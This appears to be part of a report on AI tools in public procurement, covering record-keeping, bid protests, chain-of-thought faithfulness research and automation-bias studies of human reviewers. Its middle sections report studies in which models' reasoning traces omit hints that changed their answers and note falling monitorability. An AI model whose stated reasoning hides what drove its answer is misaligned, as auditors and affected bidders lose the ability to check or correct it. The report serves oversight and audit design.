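The comparison in TRAX was possible because the reports still existed. US Special Operations Command has taken the opposite approach in a notice for a large contract, H9240026RE001, which describes the AI tool as "an output-only system" and adds, "Any generated report data is not saved." The notice, quoted in Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, allows AI to summarise proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. It says that government staff alone will make the final judgements.

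The command may have meant this partly to reassure bidders, who don't want an AI system to retain their proposals. But it could protect the proposals and still keep the reports, for example by storing the reports in the contract file under the same restrictions as the bids. If the tool invents a weakness and an evaluator copies it into the official evaluation, no record will show that the text came from the tool. The losing company would have no AI report to compare the evaluation with, and an evaluator who wrote their own assessment would have no way to prove it.

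Salient CRGT's protest suggests that a claim about AI is hard to pursue without records. GAO considered the company's allegation about AI abandoned and dismissed it without deciding whether it was true. Burr & Forman infers that the company dropped the argument because it lacked the information to support it, but Salient CRGT may also have had a weak case.

### Whether full logs invite lawsuits

A procurement manager who has read about TRAX might conclude that a short log is safest, because losing bidders can ask for every stored draft. Lawyers are already preparing to ask. The National Law Review advises contractors to use debriefings to find out whether an agency generated AI reports on their proposals and who received them. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that the case was an opportunity to see how much AI information contractors could force the government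 to hand over.

Detailed logs could also make staff defensive. An evaluator who knows that the software records page views might open a page for two seconds just to have the view recorded. Others might reword the tool's sentences so that they no longer match its output, stop writing down doubts that a lawyer could quote, or do their real work in an unlogged chatbot. Each of these would make the log less accurate and could make the review worse.

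The cases so far don't support logging less, though these worries are reasonable. The Army won in September with the AI reports in the record, and the October orders concern what the government told the court about them. Agencies can also lose by recording too little. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that in *Eleit Technology v. United States*, decided in January 2026, the court blocked an Army order because the technical evaluation didn't explain enough for a judge to review it. Rushing also expects a poorly documented human review of AI output to look arbitrary. These few cases can't show whether logging leads to more protests, and it may well do so even if agencies win most of them.

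An agency can reduce defensive behaviour by limiting what it does with the log. It could use the recorded time spent on each finding to set workloads rather than to discipline reviewers, and it could replace reviewers' names with codes unless an investigation requires them. It could also tell bidders in advance how it uses AI, as Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, suggested to Federal News Network. He distinguished using AI to check compliance from using it to evaluate proposals. A company that learns about a compliance checker from the solicitation has less reason to suspect a cover-up when it loses.

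### Exposure and influence

Even a perfect log mostly proves that a particular person had a particular output in front of them at a particular time. TRAX also had to show that the output influenced the evaluation and caused an error. GAO's "harmless error" finding adds a further difficulty, because an error may not have affected the company's chances of winning.

TRAX had evidence of most of these steps, but from different parts of the procurement. The contracting officer and two board members had received the AI report on TRAX, which was enough for the court to treat it as considered but doesn't prove that anyone opened it. The near-identical passages suggest influence, but they concerned another company. The Army conceded that one weakness assigned to TRAX was wrong, but nobody showed that it came from the tool. A log of drafts and edits could have shown whether that weakness first appeared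 in an AI report or in a board member's notes.

Different entries in a log support influence to very different degrees.

| What the log shows | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool sent the report to an evaluator | The evaluator could have read it | Whether they opened it |
| The evaluator opened it before writing the finding | Exposure | Whether it changed the finding |
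| The finding repeats the tool's sentences | Copying | Whether the evaluator had already reached the same view |
| The evaluator recorded "adequate", saw the tool's "weakness" and switched | Influence | Whether the change was a mistake |

An official can also be exposed to AI output indirectly. In the White Sands case, the Army could truthfully say that the source selection authority hadn't used AI even if the official had adopted sentences that a tool wrote for the board. The log would need to keep each sentence's origin attached as the text passed from one document to the next. Even then, it would not contain the official's own reasons. Tillipman notes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that US law assumes the official genuinely deliberates and a court can find the reasoning in the record. The official therefore still has to write down why the winner deserved the contract.

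A city could measure the tool's influence more directly with an experiment on old tenders. Suppose the tool has drafted a weakness for each of 200 staffing plans. The city shows evaluators the draft for a random 100 plans and hides it for the rest. If they record a weakness in 60 of the first group and 35 of the second, the drafts caused about 25 extra weaknesses to be recorded. Assuming that seeing a draft never stops an evaluator from recording a weakness, about 42% of the 60 wouldn't have been recorded without the tool.

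This average would help the city decide whether to keep showing drafts, but it couldn't settle a protest. The log would show that evaluators saw all 60 drafts, but not which 25 made the difference. For a particular bidder, the best evidence is a judgement the evaluator recorded before seeing the tool's. Recording one takes extra time on every finding, so the city could reserve that step for the weaknesses most likely to decide the award.

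## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

A losing bidder who asks why a tool marked down its staffing plan may receive a page of reasoning that the model wrote before it gave the score. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning describes what led to the score or is a plausible account of a score the model reached some other way.

### Trace, summary and justification

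In AI products, "reasoning" can refer to three different texts. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, which many providers show customers instead. A justification is text the model writes after the answer, for example when an evaluator asks why a staffing plan scored 3 out of 5. Because the score already exists, the justification may simply be an argument for it.

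Buyers generally can't export the full reasoning trace from the leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, no setting returns it from the company's models. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 the developer has to request it. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full trace, which a city could store but not read. Several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. An older version of the page, *extended thinking*, invited customers who needed full traces from Claude 4 models to contact sales, but that offer may no longer stand.

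OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary on request, and Google offers summaries for its Gemini models. Buyers who want the raw trace can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its open-weight models to return the raw trace by default.

| Text | Who writes it, and when | Can the buyer export it? |
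|---|---|---|
| Trace | The model, before it answers | Usually only from open-weight models |
| Summary | Often a second model, from the trace | Yes, if the developer has turned it on |
| Justification | The model, after it answers | Yes, because it is ordinary output |

If a contract only requires the supplier to log "the model's reasoning", the log could therefore contain any of the three, or an empty field. The city should specify which text it wants and require the supplier to label it in the log, because most of the research below concerns traces, and its results may not hold for summaries.

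### Planting a hint

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they plant a cause of their own and see whether the trace mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
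3. If the model switches to A, they treat the hint as the cause.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the percentage of hint-changed answers whose traces mention the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of their traces mention it, the rate is 25%.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models cues such as an answer from a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result rules out the possibility that the question affects the answer only through the written steps. It doesn't show how much of the influence passes through those steps.

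The models Turpin tested are now outdated, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of these using six kinds of hint about the answer. Young reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of completeness.

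Young then used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The rate at which they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Some newer models mention hints much more often than the two that Anthropic tested, though part of the difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

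How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type, and they acknowledged hints about an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Procurement files contain many cues like these, such as last year's score for the same company or a colleague's provisional rating. A tool could base its answer on one of them but discuss only the bid in its written reasoning.

Most reviewers will see only the finding and its stated reasons, which may leave out more than the trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for keywords about the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

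| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 93% of the traces contained such keywords, but none of the 819 visible answers did. In most of those cases, an auditor would have found a clue only by reading the trace. However, some of the keywords are ordinary words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", that a long trace could contain by chance, so the true number of acknowledgements may be lower.

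### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hint tests can seem artificial because most tenders don't contain a hint such as a professor's opinion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

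Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no. When the researchers reversed the question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 runs. Each trace looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that the model wasn't applying the same rule to both questions.

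The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version and favoured one answer, yes or no, across similar questions. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Some of these contradictions may occur because different wording makes a model recall different facts, rather than because its reasoning is unfaithful.

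The low rates for reasoning models are good news, but they are compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% score on the hint tests. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs of questions, whereas the hint tests cover only answers that a hint had already changed. A model may therefore seldom contradict itself and still fail to mention an influence when there is one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports many traces that give no false cause but wouldn't have let a reader predict what the model did.

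A city could adapt the paired questions for bids by asking the tool whether bid A's staffing plan is stronger than bid B's, then asking again with the bids in reverse order. If the tool favors A the first time and B the second, at least one of its explanations is a poor guide to how it chose.

### When the model needs the written steps

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) defends reasoning traces as evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad rather than a full account of the model's thinking. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, so the trace may well omit the suggestion. But if the model can't complete a task without written steps, at least some of those steps should appear in the trace.

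METR repeated Anthropic's test with 131 clues, some of them puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out the steps. It also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems, so models couldn't reach the answer by guessing. Across 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

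That result depends on METR's relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR gives the example of a model that gets its numbers from a clue, writes that it saw them in a dream, and then does the sum correctly in its trace. The relaxed definition counts this trace as faithful because it contains the calculation. Under the strict definition, which requires the trace to mention the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. An auditor of a tender would care about both the calculation and the source of its numbers, because a trace may multiply a monthly fee by 36 correctly and still be wrong about where the fee came from.

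METR also had another model, o3, read each trace and guess whether the model that wrote it had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the uses and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. However, METR worried that the unusual prompt it had written to make the models use the clues might also have made them mention the clues more often.

Even a detector this good would raise many false alarms in procurement. If an improper cue influenced 10 of the 1,000 findings in the boiler tender, a detector with METR's rates would flag about 10 findings correctly and 38 wrongly, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. An auditor could still read those 48 findings much more easily than all 1,000.

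How informative a trace is therefore depends on the task. Adding up prices or comparing response times across five bids takes several steps, and a trace will probably contain them. But a model may be able to judge a staffing plan "adequate" without intermediate steps and add the reasons afterwards. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found evidence of this with hints. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Before the model had written a word, the probes could predict whether it would use the hint, and their predictions were as accurate as those of another model that had read the whole trace.

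Traces may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in its newest model.

### Whether readers catch more mistakes

A reasoning trace that leaves things out could still help a reviewer notice a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) with five groups of 25 people. Each person judged AI answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, and paid them extra for correct judgements.

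The table converts the results into detection and false override rates.

| Shown with the answer | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| Trace | 45% | 24% |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% |
| Justification | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Reasoning traces made people accept more answers. People rejected fewer correct answers, which raised their overall accuracy from 54% to 60%, but they caught no more of the wrong ones. Justifications had a similar effect and the lowest detection rate. The arguments for and against had the highest detection rate, at 53% compared with 47% for no explanation. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about six detections, which is weak evidence that arguments for and against work better. A larger trial would be worth running before a city paid for that format.

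As in the detection results for justifications, participants in the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues caught fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Procurement reviewers have one advantage over both groups of participants, because they can read the bid itself.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which errors people notice in AI reasoning. They took AI explanations of moral judgements about situations shown in pictures, planted one kind of error in most of them, and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained an error.

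| Error in the reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People were worst at noticing omissions, which were also the most common fault in the reasoning of the six models studied. Reviewers may therefore miss an unfaithful trace, because failing to mention the real cause of an answer is an omission. Confident wording made faults even harder to notice. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors, so an evaluator who already dislikes a bid may miss errors in the tool's case against it.

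*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, and their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25% when they saw a model's explanations. The study is small, and the averages don't show what happened when the model was wrong. If most of its answers were right, explanations that merely persuaded people to accept them would have produced the same improvement.

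Suppliers may nevertheless present visible reasoning as a form of oversight, and researchers have encouraged them. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the share was 38%.

### Reading the trace of a bid score

Suppose the tool gives a boiler company's staffing plan 3 out of 5, and the city has the full reasoning trace. An auditor can split the trace into statements and ask what evidence would show whether each one is true.

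| Statement in the trace (invented) | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The rota on page 41 shows one engineer at night | Page 41 of the bid |
| The city requires a response within two hours | The tender documents |
| Bid C offers two engineers at night | Bid C |
| Staffing counts for 20% of the total score | The published weights |
| One engineer couldn't handle two emergencies at once | No document, but experienced evaluators could judge it |
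| The thin night cover outweighs the good training plan | No document |
| The company's size played no part | No document |

The first four statements are ordinary findings, and the auditor can check them whether or not the trace is faithful. If page 41 lists two engineers, someone should reassess the plan. The score might still be right, because the model may have reached it some other way, but the city can't use that reason to defend it.

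The last two statements are about how the model weighed the evidence, which no bid or tender document records. Yet a losing bidder is likely to care about them most. If the winner's plan also had a weakness, the dispute may be about why the model deducted more points for one weakness than for the other. Any explanation in the trace is the model's own account, and the hint tests show that such accounts often leave out what influenced the model.

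The auditor can test such claims by changing the bid. Suppose the tool gives the original plan 3 points in 18 of 20 runs, 4 points in 17 of 20 when a second night engineer is added, and 3 points in 18 of 20 when the training plan is removed. Night cover then seems to affect the score and training hardly at all, which fits the trace. The auditor can test the statement about size by replacing the company's name with a larger company's. If the score rises, the tool is using something that isn't among the published criteria, whatever the trace contains. These runs show how the tool tends to treat such plans, but they can't establish what produced the score in the file.

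### What an auditor may infer

If a trace includes an improper factor, such as last year's score, the auditor has good reason to investigate. The factor may not have affected the result, so the auditor can remove it and run the tool again to see whether the result changes.

A trace that doesn't mention an influence is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the model's faithfulness rate. Suppose the company's name influenced 100 of 1,000 scores, and the model never mentions the name when it had no influence. If the model mentions a real influence 25% of the time, 975 traces won't mention the name, and 75 of those scores (7.7%) will be affected. That is only slightly lower than the 10% risk before the auditor read the trace. If the model mentions a real influence 90% of the time, the risk falls to 1.1%. A supplier that wants the absence of a mention to count in its favour should therefore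 measure this rate on bids, with cues like those in real procurement files.

A summary adds uncertainty for the auditor, because the second model may have dropped the one sentence that mentioned the bidder's name. If the auditor has a justification instead, such a sentence may never have been written. Neither a summary nor a justification is a good basis for telling a bidder that its name had no effect on the score.

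## Getting reviewers to override wrong recommendations

Traces and justifications mostly made readers more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Designers can instead change when reviewers see the tool's answer, how long they wait for it, and how much work it takes to disagree. The table lists six such choices and why each might work.

| Design choice | In the boiler tender | Why it might help |
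|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The evaluator rates the staffing plan, then sees the tool's rating | The tool can't anchor a judgement that already exists |
| Forced pause | The screen holds the finding back for 30 seconds | The evaluator forms a view while waiting |
| Evidence without a verdict | The tool shows passages that favour "met" and passages that favour "not met" | There is no answer to approve, so the evaluator has to compare them |
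| Equal effort | Accepting and changing a finding take the same steps | Agreeing no longer saves a tired reviewer any work |
| Reasons for both | The evaluator names the page they relied on, whichever way they decide | An acceptance needs evidence too |
| Authority to disagree | Managers question acceptances as often as overrides | Agreeing stops being the safe choice |

### How far wrong advice pulls professionals

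Professional training protects people from wrong advice less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
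|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few real products would go from perfect to 30% wrong in an afternoon, although a bad software update might cause this. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to wrong advice they have reason to trust, not how often a hospital would make such mistakes.

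Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. If the pattern holds in procurement, a city should give findings that could exclude a bidder to its most experienced evaluators. Bainbridge's warning applies here because staff who have only reviewed a tool's drafts may never gain that experience.

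Language models have the same effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower, so neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

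### Making people think before they see the answer

Reviewers may follow wrong recommendations because they seldom examine each one and instead rely on a general impression of how good the tool is, which saves effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to interrupt this habit.

Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the first forcing design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise their choice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and saw a false message that the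 AI was processing the image.

The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient. "Ordinary AI advice" means that the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without any AI still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over making them pause.

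Total accuracy, shown in the first row of the table, hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. Based on the published averages, accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%, because people who think for themselves also reject some good advice.

The two effects roughly cancel when the tool is wrong a quarter of the time, but not when it is wrong 4% of the time, as in the boiler tender. There, the same changes would correct about 8 more of the 40 wrong findings but introduce errors into about 48 of the 960 correct ones. Forcing reflection would reduce errors only if the tool were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because the fall from 72% to 67% comes from rounded averages and might be partly chance. An evaluator can also open the bid after disagreeing with the tool, whereas the participants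 had only a photograph. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to force reflection on all 1,000 findings.

Users also found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they didn't like or trust these designs significantly less, but the people who most liked and trusted the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A city that chose between two tools by asking staff which they preferred could easily end up with the one whose mistakes staff catch less often.

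Forcing may also mostly benefit people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, when the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally.

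Specialists have a professional opinion to commit to, so whether they judge a case before or after seeing the AI's output may matter more for them than for online volunteers judging meals. *Who Goes First?* (2022) examines this question in clinical imaging with veterinary radiologists. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their own mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the rating, the reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

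Judging first therefore doesn't remove the tool's influence, but it records any change of mind, so the city can ask the evaluator why. "I missed the night rota on page 41" is a good answer, and "the tool is usually right" is a poor one.

### Arguments, explanations and the effort of checking

Giving reasons for an AI's recommendation can persuade reviewers to accept it even when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the effect of explanations on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is unusual in this field, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

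Presenting the evidence for and against, without a recommendation, might avoid this, because reviewers would have nothing to agree with until they had compared the two sides. There is little direct evidence that it works. Palod and colleagues found a small gain from showing arguments on both sides, but it could be due to chance, and their participants still saw the AI's answer. A tool that withheld its answer would also save the city less time. Withholding the answer makes the most sense for a disputed staffing plan and hardly any sense for a signature.

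*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a theory, borrowed from behavioural economics, of when such formats should work. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. If engaging seems worthwhile, they do the task themselves or verify the AI's answer; otherwise, they accept it. On this account, many explanations have failed because reading them doesn't make the task any easier.

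The theory fits procurement well. When a certificate is reported missing, a list of unreadable pages shortens the search for it, but a paragraph explaining why certificates matter doesn't. The theory also implies that the benefit of checking matters, which designers tend to neglect. An evaluator who gets no credit for finding a mistake and no blame for missing one has little reason to look, even when looking is easy.

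A simple signal of which recommendations need closer scrutiny may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The intervention combined a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a traffic light for each case, shown with a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

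This is one of the more promising results, because the participants were doctors, the model was recent, and the design didn't require a pause on every case. But the trial can't show which half of the design produced the result. The light also depends on the three models detecting the error. Models often make the same mistakes, and a green light beside a wrong finding would probably be worse than no light.

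### What it costs a reviewer to disagree

If accepting a finding takes one click and changing it requires a written explanation that takes two minutes, a reviewer with 14 seconds per finding could accept eight or nine in the time it takes to correct one. Agencies have good reason to require the explanation, since changing "certificate missing" to "met" could be a favour to a bidder and an auditor will want to know why it was changed. But wrongly accepting "certificate missing" harms a bidder just as much, and leaves the auditor no explanation.

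Asking reviewers to give reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for overriding them removes the imbalance. It should also make them more careful, because they expect someone to read what they wrote. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But if each acceptance took 20 seconds to justify, 1,000 of them would take more than five and a half hours, and the evaluator would soon start pasting in the same sentence. A page number might be enough for routine findings that someone chooses to check, with a written reason only where the finding could exclude a bidder or decide the ranking.

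Making it equally easy to accept or override a recommendation on the screen won't help much if disagreeing is risky for the reviewer's career. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which American bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this is consistent with the recommendation reducing the judge's liability for a mistake, since a judge who followed the algorithm can put some of the blame on it if a released defendant commits a crime.

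Public pressure also seems to make reviewers less likely to override recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little, so following the recommendations more often didn't noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

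That result seems to conflict with the idea that accountability makes people careful. Perhaps the effect depends on what people have to account for. A judge who fears a headline about one released defendant has a reason to follow the algorithm, but requiring evaluators to show which page they read gives them a reason to read it. Managers who want honest overrides should therefore ask reviewers for the evidence behind their decisions, including decisions to accept a recommendation.

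### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, the exception that Green noted, got a fairly good result even though it made disagreeing with the recommendation harder than agreeing. Its staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on everyone involved. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

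A technical fault then made the system miscalculate some of the data behind the scores. The county disclosed the fault, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score staff saw with the score the model should have given, across 11,802 calls. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

Staff often compensated for the fault. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Those investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers opened a case after more than half of them, compared with 15% for the rest of that group. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

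Staff were less good at overriding scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all calls carrying the mandatory label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake, so most of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. The need for a supervisor's approval may be part of the reason, but the hotline always had that rule, so we can't tell from the data how much it mattered.

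De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they heard the call, could still open the underlying records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The tool also gave no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to look at the records themselves.

### Judges who overrode good advice

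Bail judges in another American jurisdiction had even more freedom to disagree, and most of them used it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Before each hearing, the judge read a report with risk scores, a recommendation, and some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention.

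A lenient judge will release more people who go on to miss court or get rearrested, even if the judge predicts behaviour well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone in a given risk group.

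Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the other 10% did better. Among the judges who did worse, discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in similar cases, and had similar years of experience. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

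This is the best evidence for Lobel's position among the studies of real decisions. Making overrides easier for all 62 judges might well have led to worse decisions. The evidence also confirms that an override rate can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers thought their estimates were too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably.

### Overseers with a discriminatory adviser

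Noticing that a tool is biased throughout is a different task from catching a single wrong finding. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which participants saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, and others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans.

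The researchers told participants whether they had the fair or the generic AI, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI.

Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. A tool can evidently change the overall result even when people ignore much of its advice. Payment may also have influenced participants' choices. They earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones, so following the discriminatory advice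 could increase their earnings.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its most useful finding for design is probably that the warning failed. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but people in this study who had been told exactly what was wrong with the advice used it anyway. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, both of which a city could provide without changing the software.

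### Why the studies disagree

Radiologists followed wrong suggestions, screeners resisted many wrong scores, and judges rejected good recommendations. These findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Dratsch's main figures come from cases where the advice was wrong, so they measure the detection rate. The bail study weighs good overrides against bad ones, and most of the recommendations it covers were presumably sound, so false overrides count heavily in its result.

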